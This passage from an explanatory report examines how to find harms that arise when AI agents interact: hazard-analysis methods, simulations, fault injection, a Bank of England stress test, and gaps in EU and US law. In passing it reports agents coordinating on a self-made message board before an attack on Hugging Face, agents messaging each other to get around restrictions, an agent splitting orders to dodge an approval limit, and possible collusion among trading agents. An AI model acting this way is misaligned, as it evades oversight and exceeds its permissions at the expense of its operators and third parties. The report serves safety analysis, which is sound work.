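The first pattern combines accumulation with a shared cause, and the third is a feedback loop. A pre-release evaluation of the model would miss both, because they depend on months of use.

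The patterns are plausible, but the researchers had no operational data to check whether they occur. FRAM is meant for observing how people really work, while published documents describe how a company intends them to work. The researchers also had to set aside FRAM's usual assumption that machines vary little. FRAM also assumes that everyone is doing their best under imperfect conditions, so it is poorly suited to an agent that deliberately evades its monitors. To their credit, the researchers report two other patterns they dropped, one because it was unrealistic given the safeguards and the other because it was ordinary software maintenance.

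### How many hazards each method reveals

In a study of an aircraft's wheel brakes, Leveson and colleagues compared STPA with the aviation industry's standard process, which includes FMEA and fault trees. They reported that STPA revealed hazards the standard process had omitted, particularly ones involving software, people and operations. Supporters of STPA often cite this study, but Leveson invented STPA, so more independent comparisons are needed.

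In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015), 21 students analysed a train door, a car's anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Three teams of seven used each method once, on a different system each time. The researchers counted software safety requirements, such as "the door must not open while the train is moving", rather than hazards.

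| Average result | STPA | FMEA | Fault trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all requirements | 44% | 33% | 23% |
| Share of all types of requirement | 70% | 60% | 30% |
| Time taken | 116 minutes | 94 minutes | 88 minutes |

The students listed 36 percent more requirements with STPA than with FMEA, but STPA took 23 percent longer, so its advantage per hour was only about 10 percent. Sessions lasted two hours, so some teams using STPA may have run out of time.

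The exact shares in the first row (0.443, 0.326 and 0.231) add up to 1, which is possible only if no requirement appeared on two methods' lists or if the researchers counted duplicates separately. The shares therefore show the relative length of the lists, but not how much one method added to another. The sample is also smaller than 21, because each team submitted a joint list, which makes three lists per method. Most of the students had little experience of safety analysis, and experts might have got different results.

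*Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) found almost no such advantage. The researchers applied FMEA to a car's collision-warning and automatic braking system and compared the results with an earlier STPA of the same system. FMEA identified 21 hazards and STPA 22, with 30 different hazards in all. They judged the results similar, although the STPA described causes in more detail, especially delayed or missing signals. Neither analysis included a hazard from human error, perhaps because the system involves little human input.

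The overlap between the two analyses is more informative than their totals. The study's detailed comparison lists 11 hazards that appeared only in the STPA and eight that appeared only in the FMEA. A diagram in the same article gives nine for the STPA, apparently because two STPA hazards each correspond to two in the FMEA. The count depends partly on how finely analysts divide hazards, so a longer list does not necessarily cover more.

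The overlap also allows a rough estimate of what both methods missed. If matching hazards are counted once, the FMEA found 19 and the STPA found 11 of those, or 58 percent. If the STPA's 22 hazards were also 58 percent of everything there was to find, the total would be

19 × 22 / 11 = 38

so about eight hazards would have escaped both. Biologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations. It assumes that the two searches were independent, but both methods probably reveal the obvious hazards first, in which case the true total would be higher.

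Other comparisons assess the methods differently. *Comparison of the HAZOP, FMEA, FRAM, and STPA Methods* (Zio, 2022) uses a model of how readily people accept a technology to evaluate all four on automatic emergency brakes. For systems that rely heavily on software, *A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation* favours STPA over functional hazard analysis, which starts from the failure of a system's functions.

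These studies support using STPA alongside FMEA more strongly than replacing FMEA with it. In the car study, a team that switched from FMEA to STPA would have found 11 new hazards but missed eight that FMEA had identified. None of the studies examined independently owned AI agents, so they don't show whether STPA would have an advantage there.

### Different analysts, different hazards

McCormack, Read and Hulme compared STPA, FRAM and two other methods on an imaginary workplace in *Using systems thinking-based risk assessment methods to assess hazardous manual tasks*. STPA matched a benchmark analysis best, with the highest share of correct risks and the second-lowest rate of false alarms. But only one analyst used each method, so the differences in results may be due to the analysts rather than the methods.

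In *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods*, Hulme and Stanton directly measured agreement among 30 expert analysts. One of the three methods they tested was CAST, which applies the ideas behind STPA to past accidents. Agreement was weak to moderate for all three, though significantly higher for CAST than for the others. Analysts looking for future hazards may agree even less, since they have no accident to limit their choices.

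Carlucci and colleagues accept that other analysts would probably have drawn a different control structure and found different hazards. They argue that the method makes such judgments visible so that others can check them. Readers can see that their STPA has only three controllers, but must work out for themselves what a fourth might add.

A practical remedy is to have several people work separately and then combine their lists. *Network hazard Analysis and Risk Management Systems risk assessment validation* tested another systems-based method, Net-HARMS, against an expert analysis. Individual participants did poorly, but their combined results were significantly better. If each analyst finds 40 percent of the hazards and their omissions are independent, three analysts together will find 78 percent. The gain will be smaller if they all learned the method on the same course and miss the same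 hazards as a result. Combined lists also include everyone's false alarms, which someone has to sort out.

### The work involved

Even for a simplified company with seven control actions, Carlucci and colleagues' analysis produced about 250 loss scenarios. At the same rate, the 21 rows of their STECA table would produce about 750. A language model generated the scenarios, the researchers checked them, and another copy of the model sorted them into about 30 general types. This saves time, but the researchers acknowledge that it may bias which scenarios people consider. If the company's agent runs on a similar model, the analysis could miss the same problems the agent does.

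The work still grows more slowly than in a search through all combinations. Doubling the number of control actions roughly doubles the rows in an STPA, whereas doubling the number of parts roughly quadruples the pairs. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* also cites a trial at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects whose correction would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. This suggests that a small team can get useful results, although the judgment about prevented incidents was made in retrospect.

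Neither STPA nor FRAM produces likelihoods. One advantage is that nobody can drop a late confirmation from the list by multiplying two small probabilities as if they were independent. But a company with 250 scenarios and money to address ten still has to choose. Carlucci and colleagues don't rank their scenarios because too little data is public, and they leave ranking to companies that have the data. Analysts using STPA can at least start with the scenarios that could cause the worst losses, because the method links every scenario to its possible losses.

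### What lies outside the boundary

STPA can reveal some dangers from outsiders even if the analyst has not identified those outsiders. For the retailer whose agent grants goodwill vouchers, giving a voucher is unsafe if the customer already has one. An analyst could list this unsafe action without having heard of shopping agents, because STPA assumes the worst conditions outside the system. FMEA would not prompt the analyst to consider this case, since the retailer's agent has not failed. But an analyst using STPA would still miss the other shops that lose money to the same shopping agent, because the retailer's analysis lists only its own losses.

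The control diagram also represents relationships between equals poorly. Rismani and colleagues note that STPA describes every relationship as control and feedback, which is a poor fit for people who decide together or influence one another. Agents have such relationships too. On the message board before the Hugging Face attack, one agent's go-ahead persuaded another to continue, although the first had no authority over the second.

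Carlucci and colleagues drew their boundary around the AI company and defined losses from its point of view, such as lost secrets, revenue and control over its own systems. Their STPA shows the agent as a single box, so it has no link between agents, though the STECA description mentions that agents may message one another to get around restrictions. The attack on Hugging Face, a month after the study appeared, crossed this kind of company boundary. It would be unfair to fault the study for leaving out such attacks, because it was about writing code, not hacking tests. But its list of losses could include damage to another company only indirectly, for example through the AI company's reputation or legal position.

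A wider analysis boundary brings in more hazards, but also people whose actions the analyst cannot change. An STPA of Waymo alone would include the assistants and the cars. Only an STPA of the whole city would treat "dispatcher asks Waymo to move a car" as a control action and prompt the analyst to ask what happens if the dispatcher is on hold for 53 minutes. The city could diagram that system, but it would need Waymo's staffing figures to work out how long the hold might last.

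## Simulations, staged tests and stress tests of several systems together

STPA does not show how long a dispatcher would wait on hold. Finding that out requires tracing the connections between the real systems or running the systems together.

### Dependency mapping

A dependency map starts from a list of systems and what each needs to work, such as a model, data, tools, a cloud region or staff. The analyst then lists what each supplier needs, and continues for as long as suppliers will answer. The analyst can read the finished map in reverse to find every system that would stop or go wrong if a particular supplier did.

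The map would show that the retailer's two refund agents use the same search index, even though their models come from different developers. If the index also includes notes that the agents write, the map would show a path from the agents to the index and back, which is a possible feedback loop.

In their 2025 guidance for Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, Reid and colleagues recommend tracing a whole task from agent to agent to find where one failure could spread. They also look for functions that only one agent can perform. To find hidden similarities, they compare the agents' base models, the data used to adapt them and the wording of their instructions.

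A map shows that an error could pass from one system to another, but not whether it would fade or grow on the way.

### A welfare scenario from agents to harm

Analysts can also use a map to work out a scenario step by step. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, a December 2025 study from the Fraunhofer institute FOKUS in Berlin, introduces Agentology, a graphical notation for this. Its structure diagrams use different symbols for predictable software, software whose behaviour varies by chance, and people, and different lines for passing on information, communicating, and coordinating through a shared environment. Its process diagrams show the order of events with solid arrows and feedback with dashed ones.

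The researchers built scenarios for an electricity grid and a welfare system. In the grid, trading agents buy because prices are rising, which raises prices further. In the welfare system, authorities use agents to check claims and citizens use agents to submit them:

1. A citizen's agent applies for a benefit. The authority's agent has no data on ethnicity, but the applicant's postcode is correlated with it, and the agent labels the applicant "high risk".
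2. The label reaches other authorities without the data behind it, and their agents treat it as a fact.
3. These agents use similar data and scoring rules, so they reach the same verdict, which looks like independent confirmation.
4. The authorities demand more documents from such applicants, delay their cases and inspect their homes. More inspections uncover more violations, which seem to justify the label.
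5. Some people stop applying. The system registers this as lower need, and the government reduces the budget.
6. People lose trust in the authorities and avoid them, or have their agents withdraw.

Some invented numbers show how misleading the third step can be. Suppose 2 percent of applicants cheat, and a check flags 80 percent of cheats and 10 percent of honest applicants. After one flag, the chance that an applicant is cheating is

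0.02 · 0.8 / (0.02 · 0.8 + 0.98 · 0.1) ≈ 14 percent

Three independent flags would raise the probability to 91 percent. If the second and third authorities only repeat the first flag, it stays at 14 percent, but an official who sees three flags may well assume it is 91 percent.

The early steps have a precedent in SyRI, a Dutch program that looked for welfare fraud in data such as addresses and household size. According to the study, authorities used it only in poor neighbourhoods, could pass its warnings to other agencies and did not tell the people concerned. The later steps are much more speculative, because SyRI was not a group of interacting agents and the researchers know of no such group in welfare administration.

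The study identifies 17 risks but does not estimate their likelihood. The researchers acknowledge that their coverage is incomplete and that the notation has a syntax but no semantics. Two analysts can draw the same diagram but have no formal rule for working out what the system in it would do.

### Agent-based simulation

A simulation can show how strong the links in such a chain are. It needs agents, channels between them, an artificial environment that responds to them, and the safeguards that will apply in use. The analyst lets the agents act for many rounds, repeats the run because chance affects the outcome, and then varies one thing at a time, such as the number of agents. This produces a range of outcomes and sometimes reveals a threshold at which the group's behaviour changes.

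In traditional agent-based models, such as the simulation of AI-run portfolios, agents follow rules that the analyst wrote. Reid and colleagues recommend putting the real AI agents into the simulation, set up exactly as they will be in use. They also suggest rewording the agents' instructions to see whether the results hold, because even a small change to one agent's instructions can alter the group's behaviour.

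Their guidance covers only agents that one organisation controls. It describes six failure modes, each with an invented example.

| Failure mode | Example | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Cascading reliability failures | A forecasting agent misreads 10,500 units as 105,000, and other agents buy materials and book trucks to match | Plant the error and add up the cost |
| Communication failures | A grid agent reports that a substation is "stable", without mentioning that it cannot yet carry a full load; a publicity agent announces that power is back | Vary the wording and look for ambiguous terms in the logs |
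| Monoculture collapse | Five fraud-detection agents with one base model miss the same new scheme | Give all five the same unfamiliar cases |
| Conformity bias | A panel of agents adopts the first marketing plan that a member proposes | Change the order in which agents contribute |
| Deficient theory of mind (wrong assumptions about other agents) | One agent orders extra game consoles while another raises the price by 250 percent, so few sell | Have each agent predict the others' next actions |
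| Mixed motives | One agent requires approval for orders above $10,000, so another splits its orders into $9,999 purchases | Track the company's profit as well as each agent's own target |

As with the two booksellers, a test at a fixed price would miss the problem with the game consoles, but a simulation with both agents would probably reveal the unsold stock on the first run.

Testers also have to choose what to measure. The number of messages that express agreement may be a poor measure of how well agents coordinate. An agent's explanation of its action may not match the process that produced the action. Testers who use a language model to read the logs should first compare its judgments with those of people on a sample.

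### Fault injection

In fault injection, testers deliberately break something in a working system and record what happens. Reid and colleagues suggest cutting communication channels, making tools unreliable, withholding important information and inserting a malfunctioning agent. For the misread forecast, they would plant the false figure in a sandbox and add up the cost of unnecessary materials, overtime and transport. They would then show a manager the resulting plans and time how long the manager takes to trace the problem to the forecast.

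Fault injection makes rare faults easier to study because the tester does not have to wait for them:

P(harm) = P(fault) · P(harm | fault)

Suppose an agent misreads one chart in 1,000, and 20 of 50 runs with a planted misreading end in a wrong order. The chance of a wrong order is then 1/1,000 × 20/50, or 1 in 2,500 per chart. Without planting the error, the testers would need about 7,500 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one wrong order.

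Testers can plant only the faults they have thought of, and planting them in pairs again creates too many combinations to test. They may also overlook harm that requires no fault. The shopping agent that collected forty vouchers was working properly, so to catch this, a tester would have to treat a persistent customer as a disturbance. Reid and colleagues advise making testers independent of the development team, or rewarding them for finding problems, because developers have deadlines.

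### Staged testing

Staged testing exposes a group of agents to real conditions gradually. At each stage, the team compares the results with those of the previous stage and investigates any discrepancy before going further. The table summarises the four stages that Reid and colleagues recommend.

| Stage | What it can provide | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Simple simulations | First clues to how agents cooperate or compete | Behaviour that differs between a simple game and real work |
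| Realistic sandbox | Evidence that the group works under realistic limits | Features of the particular company that the sandbox does not reproduce |
| Pilot | Evidence from real use on a small scale | Coordination problems that the extra human supervision hides |
| Full use with monitoring | Evidence of known problems, and reports of unexpected ones | Problems that nobody measures or reports |

At every stage, they would ask whether the test covers the relevant cases, measures what it is supposed to, predicts real results and applies in other settings. They would also consider what would happen if someone relied on the test and it was wrong.

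A pilot can miss harm that depends on scale. In the illustrative robotaxi queue, 200 cars with the full team of 20 assistants had no backlog. The company could correct for this by reducing the team along with the fleet. With seven assistants and each car requesting help after every ten minutes of driving, the team could answer only 14 requests a minute, and 60 of the 200 cars would be standing still. The pilot would still have to include a simulated power cut.

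### A stress test of the UK financial system

Stress tests in finance usually examine how firms in one sector would cope with a shock. The Bank of England (2024) instead asked roughly 50 firms, including banks, insurers, pension schemes and hedge funds, how they would respond to the same crisis. It describes the exercise as the first of its kind in the world.

The imaginary crisis lasted ten business days and began with a sudden rise in geopolitical tension. The Bank gave the firms a daily narrative and the movements of about 40 prices and other market indicators. Yields on UK government bonds (gilts) rose by 1.15 percentage points, and a hedge fund defaulted.

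In the first round, firms estimated their losses and reported what they would sell, borrow or lend. The Bank combined the answers, estimated how firms outside the exercise would behave, and compared what the participants expected of one another. In the second round, the Bank made the scenario more severe to reflect the firms' reactions, and participants reconsidered their answers.

Firms other than banks faced about £94 billion in margin calls, which are demands for cash or securities to cover possible losses. They met most of their immediate needs by pledging securities. Many also expected to borrow more through repo, a form of short-term loan backed by securities, but the banks generally did not intend to lend more. A firm that tested only its own plan would not have discovered this mismatch.

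The combined answers also showed that several kinds of firm would try to sell corporate bonds faster than others would buy them. Some of the sellers were pension schemes that needed money to restore the safety buffers of funds they invest in. Those buffers had helped make the gilt market more resilient, but restoring them put pressure on the corporate bond market.

The Bank of England considers the exercise more useful for understanding how firms interact than for predicting the size of losses, for three reasons. The figures are based on firms' positions on 31 October 2023, when hedge funds lent more cash in the gilt repo market than they borrowed. During 2024 they became large net borrowers, so a refusal to lend to them might now do more damage. Large firms are also overrepresented, and firms might act differently in a real panic.

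### Plans to include AI

The Bank has since begun a second system-wide exercise, on private markets, and is studying several kinds of AI risk separately. In March 2026 it was planning to war-game an economic shock from AI, including job losses and business failures, according to Bloomberg's *Bank of England to Scenario Plan an AI Shock Amid Job Loss Fears* (2026).

In April, Bank of England Deputy Governor Sarah Breeden wrote to members of parliament that the Bank was working with other countries' authorities to understand how AI agents might affect trading. Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026) reports that the Bank's tests were to focus on herding, which could deepen a sell-off. Breeden rejected a parliamentary committee's view that the Bank was taking a "wait-and-see" approach.

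A stress test planned for 2027 will include threats from advanced AI, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). The test will examine how financial institutions would cope with sophisticated cyberattacks and the resulting disruption to services. This is a useful test of a shared shock, but herding would come from the firms' own agents, even without an attack.

A scenario that begins with a crisis may also miss harm that develops in calm markets. Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, has warned that trading agents could collude (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). Testers would need to look for collusion on ordinary days as well.

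### Limits of joint tests

A simulation contains only the interactions its builders allow. Before the attack on Hugging Face, agents that were supposed to work alone set up a message board. A simulation without a shared place to write could not have reproduced this. Testers can give agents more freedom, but then they need stronger containment.

Simulated participants may also be too similar. Suppose one language model plays 1,000 customers, and their choices have an average correlation of 0.1. By the formula for independent votes, they provide about as much evidence as

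1,000 / (1 + 999 · 0.1) ≈ 10

independent customers. Such a simulation may exaggerate herding and miss the one unusual customer who causes trouble. If the real agents will all run on one model, however, the similarity is realistic and the test should include it.

Detecting rare problems takes many runs. If a problem occurs in none of N runs, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/N, at the 95 percent confidence level. Anthropic ran its experiment with incompatible tasks 120 times per model, so it could have missed a problem that occurs in 2.5 percent of runs. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 runs without the problem, or 12,000 hours at four hours per run.

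To allow for differences between a simulation and real use, Reid and colleagues suggest multiplying the observed failure rate p by a safety factor n. But if the simulation produced no failures, p · n is zero however large n is. A cautious team could then replace p with 3/N, where N is the number of runs. After 300 runs without a failure, a safety factor of 5 would give a failure rate of 5 · 3/300, or 5 percent. The choice of n remains a judgment, and no factor can account for an interaction that the simulation leaves out.

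Owners may also refuse to share the data that a joint test needs. Finadium's *BoE SWES results show NBFIs struggle for repo under stress* reports that participation in the Bank's exercise was voluntary and that firms calculated their own responses. Owners of AI agents could similarly run their agents privately on a common scenario and report only the agents' actions.

This would protect the agents' instructions, but a few rounds of reports would not be enough to measure a strong feedback loop. Two rounds capture 75 percent of the eventual total disturbance if each round adds half as much as the one before, but only 19 percent if each adds 90 percent as much. Automated exchanges between the agents would allow more rounds, but their owners would have to agree to connect them.

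### What each technique can reveal

The ratings below are judgments based on how each technique works. They assume that the analyst has included the relevant systems.

| Technique | Compound | Common cause | Cascade | Feedback loop | Accumulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency mapping | Partly: shows links, not coincidences | Yes | Partly: shows the route, not the size | Partly: shows the loop, not its strength | No |
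| Agent-based simulation | Yes, if both conditions occur in a run | Yes, if the agents share the real dependency | Yes | Yes | Only in long runs |
| Staged testing | Only if the conditions coincide | Partly | Partly: a pilot may be too small | Partly: a pilot may be too small | Yes, with long monitoring against a fixed baseline |
| Fault injection | Yes, if testers plant the faults together | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the run continues long enough | Rarely |
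| System-wide stress test | Yes, within the chosen scenario | Yes | Yes | Partly: few rounds | No |

A team short of time could start with the map, which usually takes little work, and use it to choose which agents to simulate together and which shared services to switch off. The team also needs a fixed baseline from the first day of use to track accumulation.

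## Who is responsible for finding interaction harms

The Bank of England could ask 50 firms to respond to the same imaginary crisis because its job includes overseeing the whole financial system. Few authorities have a similar job for AI. Most laws on AI risk give each company duties for its own models or products, so an interaction harm may fall outside everyone's duties.

### The ownership argument

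The argument has four steps:

1. A legal duty to assess risk applies to an object, such as a model or a product, and to an actor, usually the company that develops the object (the provider) or the one that uses it (the deployer).
2. The actor has to look for harm that this object could cause.
3. An interaction harm comes from how several objects act on one another, and no single company provides or deploys the combination.
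4. Every company can therefore fulfil its duty while nobody examines the combination.

The third step assumes managerial independence, one of Maier's two tests for a system of systems. That assumption does not hold when one company runs all the agents. The company may still leave tasks unassigned, as in the published safety frameworks that do not name anyone to pause a model, but its managers can correct that.

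The second step is open to challenge, because a duty to examine one product can include examining its surroundings. A car maker, for example, has to consider rain even though it does not control the weather. Whether the conclusion follows depends on how each law describes the duty, and on whether a company can learn enough about other companies' systems to fulfil it.

### Three companies and a missing payment

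Suppose a freelancer sells work through an online marketplace and asks it to send this month's earnings to a new account at the same bank. The marketplace's agent holds payments to new accounts for two days, then releases them if the recipient's fraud score is below 50. An identity-checking company's agent calculates that score, and the bank's agent updates the freelancer's credit rating.

| Day | Event |
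|---|---|
| 1 | The marketplace's agent holds the payment; the fraud score is 30 |
| 2 | The bank's agent finds that the usual payment is missing and lowers the credit rating |
| 3 | The identity company's agent adds 25 points because the rating fell; the score is now 55, so the marketplace's agent extends the hold |
| 4 onwards | The rating cannot recover until the payment arrives, and the payment cannot arrive until the rating recovers |

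Each rule is sensible. The hold gives people time to report a stolen account, a missing payment can be a sign of financial trouble, and a sudden fall in a credit rating can mean that a criminal has taken over an account. Suppose also that each company has tested its agent and complied with the law and its contracts. In the marketplace's tests, the fraud score stayed at 30, so every payment went out on day 3. In the bank's tests, late payments arrived within days and the ratings recovered.

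If this happens to 1,000 freelancers and each pays €60 in overdraft and late-rent fees, together they lose €60,000. Any of the companies could prevent this. The marketplace could use the fraud score from day 1, the bank could wait a week before lowering a rating, or the identity company could ignore a drop that follows a held payment. But the bank does not know about the hold, the marketplace does not know the bank's rule, and the identity company keeps its formula secret so that criminals cannot work around it.

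### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The AI Act's main duties for products apply to high-risk AI systems, in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the amendment postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in regulated products. As of December 2026, they are not yet binding.

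The European Commission's amended text of *Article 9* requires the provider of a high-risk system to identify "the known and the reasonably foreseeable risks" that the system can pose in its intended use. The article uses the word "interaction" to mean how the Act's requirements affect one another, not encounters between AI systems. It also covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through the system's design or technical information. A provider may therefore leave out a danger it finds if only another company could remove it.

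The European Commission's *Annex IV* requires the provider's technical documentation to describe how the system interacts with outside hardware or software, "including with other AI systems". A provider could probably satisfy this with a diagram and a list of connections. That would be a useful start for a dependency map, but the requirement does not make anyone consider what could go wrong at each connection.

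The European Commission's *Article 72*, on monitoring after a product's release, has the most direct wording. "Where relevant", the provider's monitoring must include "an analysis of the interaction with other AI systems". The European Commission's *Recital 155*, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, adds other devices and software. A provider would have to collect data on real interactions and look for patterns. The findings could also affect the design, because an interaction found through monitoring is arguably a known risk from then on, and Article 9 requires the provider to address known risks that it can reduce.

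The scope of this duty depends heavily on the words "where relevant", which the article does not define. The article also does not entitle the provider to data from the other system's owner. Since monitoring starts only once the product is in use, it may find a harm only after people have suffered it. The Commission must publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans by 2 September 2027. If the template required providers to list the main kinds of outside system and report one test with each, the duty would become much more concrete at little cost.

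### General-purpose models

Providers of the most advanced general-purpose models have separate duties. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, they must test their models and "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level", including risks from the models' use. The Act counts a risk as systemic only if it is specific to these models' capabilities and can spread "at scale across the value chain", so the duty may cover fewer interaction harms than its wording suggests.

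Hacker and colleagues read "specific" to mean that a risk counts only if it is significantly greater in the most advanced models than in others. The freelancer's loop would not qualify, because three simple programs could produce it. They also point out that a value chain runs downwards, from a model to the products built on it. The Digital Services Act deals with harm that spreads sideways among a platform's users. An error that passes between agents of unrelated companies also spreads sideways.

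They propose defining systemic risk by its effects and setting separate thresholds for which companies have duties. Lawmakers could then recognise that small models cause systemic harm and still spare small companies the paperwork. This would improve the definition, but each duty would still belong to one provider.

Providers can demonstrate compliance by following a code of practice published in July 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the code's safety chapter far more demanding than current industry practice. *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) limits the chapter to models, but signatories should consider, as far as they can reasonably foresee it, "other software into which the model may be integrated". This clearly covers a model inside the bank's own software, but less clearly covers the model's interactions with the marketplace's agent.

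An appendix to the code goes further and lists collusion, miscoordination and conflict with other AI systems among the model tendencies that can be a source of risk. To assess these properly, a provider would need to test several agents together, though it could use copies of its own model. But the code's list of specified risks concentrates on weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, so providers will probably look at interactions mainly in those areas. The European Commission plans for its AI Office to review the code at least every two years, which makes the code easier to strengthen than the Act.

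### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53 requires large developers of frontier models, the most advanced kind, to publish how they assess catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. Only certain kinds of incident count, such as help with biological weapons or a model's escape from its developer's control.

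The definition excludes harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute to it, which implies that combined harm counts when the contribution was material. A developer would therefore have good reason to assess whether many copies of its model could carry out a large cyberattack together. The definition also requires a single incident, so it does not cover harm that accumulates slowly. It could also exclude harm from many small contributions, since each one might not be material.

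New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 also target large developers of frontier models. None of the three laws would require a company that connects agents built on rented models to assess the combination.

The table applies the European and Californian texts to the freelancer's case, assuming that the EU duties are in force.

| Text | Who would have a duty? | Would it lead them to the loop? |
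|---|---|---|
| Article 9 | The provider of the bank's agent, because credit scoring is high-risk | Only if the loop is reasonably foreseeable |
| Annex IV | The same provider | It would document links to outside AI systems |
| Article 72 | The same provider | Possibly, after release and with enough data |
| Article 55 and the code | The provider of an advanced model that one of the agents uses | Probably not, because the loop does not depend on advanced capabilities |
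| SB 53 | The developer of such a model | No, because the loss is far too small |

The identity company probably has no duty under Article 9, because the Act exempts systems for detecting financial fraud from its high-risk category for credit scoring. The marketplace's agent is probably not on the high-risk list either. The law would therefore require an analysis from only one of the three, and that company's provider would not have the other two companies' rules.

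### Do existing rules already fill the gap?

The current duty to consider foreseeable risks partly addresses interaction harms, because it includes foreseeable interactions. The duty also becomes stricter with time, since no provider can call shopping agents unforeseeable once they are common. But a company can foresee only what its knowledge allows. The bank could expect some payments to arrive late, but would hardly expect a loop through another company's secret formula. The duty also doesn't cover products outside the high-risk list, which probably include the retailer's refund agent.

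Another reply is that companies will look for harm in advance if they have to pay for it afterwards. Suppose finding the loop before launch would cost €30,000, which is worthwhile because the loss is €60,000. If the freelancers recovered the full amount and the three companies split the bill equally, each company would pay €20,000. No company would then spend €30,000 alone, although all three would gain by spending €10,000 each. In practice the incentive is even weaker, because few people sue over €60.

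The freelancers could show that each company's rule was necessary for the loss, but it would be harder to show that any company was careless. In larger groups, causation is also hard to prove, because removing one of 10,000 agents may change nothing. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, describes harms with no decisive contributor for victims to pursue.

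Some liability law takes interactions between products into account. Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, a court deciding whether a product is defective must consider the foreseeable effects of other products used with it. The directive covers injury, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial losses such as overdraft fees.

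A sector regulator can address interaction harms that no single company is responsible for, if it oversees everyone involved. After the Überlingen collision, aviation authorities could set one rule for pilots, controllers and the makers of TCAS. In the freelancer's case, a financial regulator supervises the bank, a data protection authority may supervise the identity company, and the marketplace deals mainly with consumer authorities. Each could approve its own part, and no regulator would be responsible for how the parts interact.

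Overlapping laws can have the same effect. If a very large platform builds an AI model into its service and meets its risk duties under the Digital Services Act, the AI Act presumes it has also met the corresponding duties for the model, unless significant new risks emerge. Hacker and colleagues argue that this can work only if the platform assesses the model and the service together. For a search engine with a built-in chatbot, that means testing the model and also studying how the engine's reach turns the model's errors into a problem for society.

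### Three tiers of common governance

The Australian report starts with who is in a position to act on each risk. It sorts groups of agents into three tiers by the minimum common governance that binds any two of them.

| Tier | What binds the agents | Who can act | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular | One organisation governs them all | That organisation | The retailer's refund agent and its checking agent |
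| Federated | Several organisations accept common rules and use shared infrastructure | Each organisation for its own agents, and the framework for what passes between them | Sellers' pricing agents on one online marketplace |
| Open | No common authority, and at most voluntary standards | Each organisation for its own agents, and often nobody for the rest | The retailer's agent and another company's shopping agent |

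A contract between the marketplace and the identity company would not make the freelancer's case federated, because the weakest link determines the tier and the bank has not signed the contract. Reid and colleagues also warn that companies can misjudge their tier. A customer-service agent built for human customers seems to belong to the singular tier, but can leave it as soon as a customer sends their own agent.

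In the federated tier, the common rules can require joint tests and the framework can provide a place to run them. Similarly, a flight from Sydney to Singapore involves two national regulators and two air traffic control systems, but a shared framework makes it routine. A shared test environment would also require fewer agreements. Fifty companies would need 1,225 agreements to arrange tests in pairs, but only 50 if each joined a common environment.

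Some risks need a framework because the companies involved benefit from them. Reid and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations, which found that in markets with only two or three stations, margins rose by roughly 36 percent after the stations adopted pricing algorithms. A station's owner has little reason to look for a harm that raises profits. The operator of an online marketplace could look for matching price rises across all sellers and suspend the agents involved.

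In the open tier, a company can restrict what its agent may do, which makes the agent less useful, or test it against likely visitors, such as copies of itself. It is not obvious who should do the other tasks. Nobody can require every agent to carry a verifiable identity. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could link more than 1.5 million agents to only about 17,000 people. If a failure spreads across several platforms, no operator can stop it alone, and it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it interrupted other companies' business.

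The framework identifies these gaps but does not fill them, and Reid and colleagues deliberately make no policy recommendations. Their interviews with companies in mid-2026 indicate that few organisations yet connect agents across business functions on purpose, which suggests a reason to wait. But they argue that shared infrastructure is cheaper to build now than after large numbers of agents depend on other infrastructure. That argument is more convincing for identities and logs, which have many uses, than for detailed rules about encounters that are still rare.

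### Dividing the work by role

Governments could also assign duties along the supply chain. Agent developers would set rules for how agents delegate tasks and share information, and would analyse how errors might spread or return. Deployers would test their agents together, even if each had passed its own tests. Cloud platforms would isolate agents from one another to contain failures.

This division gives most tasks to someone with the means to do them, and it would suit the retailer's two refund agents well. It works less well for limits on a whole market, or for tests across companies that happen to use the same model, because no single role includes those tasks. Calling them a shared responsibility does not close the original gap unless someone also appoints a coordinator and pays for the work.

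### Financial regulation as a model

After the 2008 financial crisis, governments made public bodies responsible for finding risks to the financial system as a whole. Hacker and colleagues point out that EU law since 2010 has defined systemic risk in finance as "a risk of disruption in the financial system", with potentially serious consequences for the wider economy. The same law created the European Systemic Risk Board, which looks for these risks and issues warnings and recommendations. Those who receive a recommendation must follow it or explain why they have not. In the UK, the Financial Policy Committee can also give binding directions to other regulators.

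Financial authorities have since extended their supervision to critical suppliers. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, in force since January 2025, they can inspect technology companies on which many financial firms depend. They named the first group in November 2025, a month after the AWS outage, which included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. This supervision makes the authorities responsible for finding out how many banks an outage would disrupt at the same time, though it may not prevent the next one.

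An authority for AI could begin in the same way, with the models and tools that most agents use. It would need the power to request data and organise joint tests, and it would have to compete with AI companies for engineers. Suppliers could fund it through fees, as they do in European finance, and would probably pass some of the cost on to customers.

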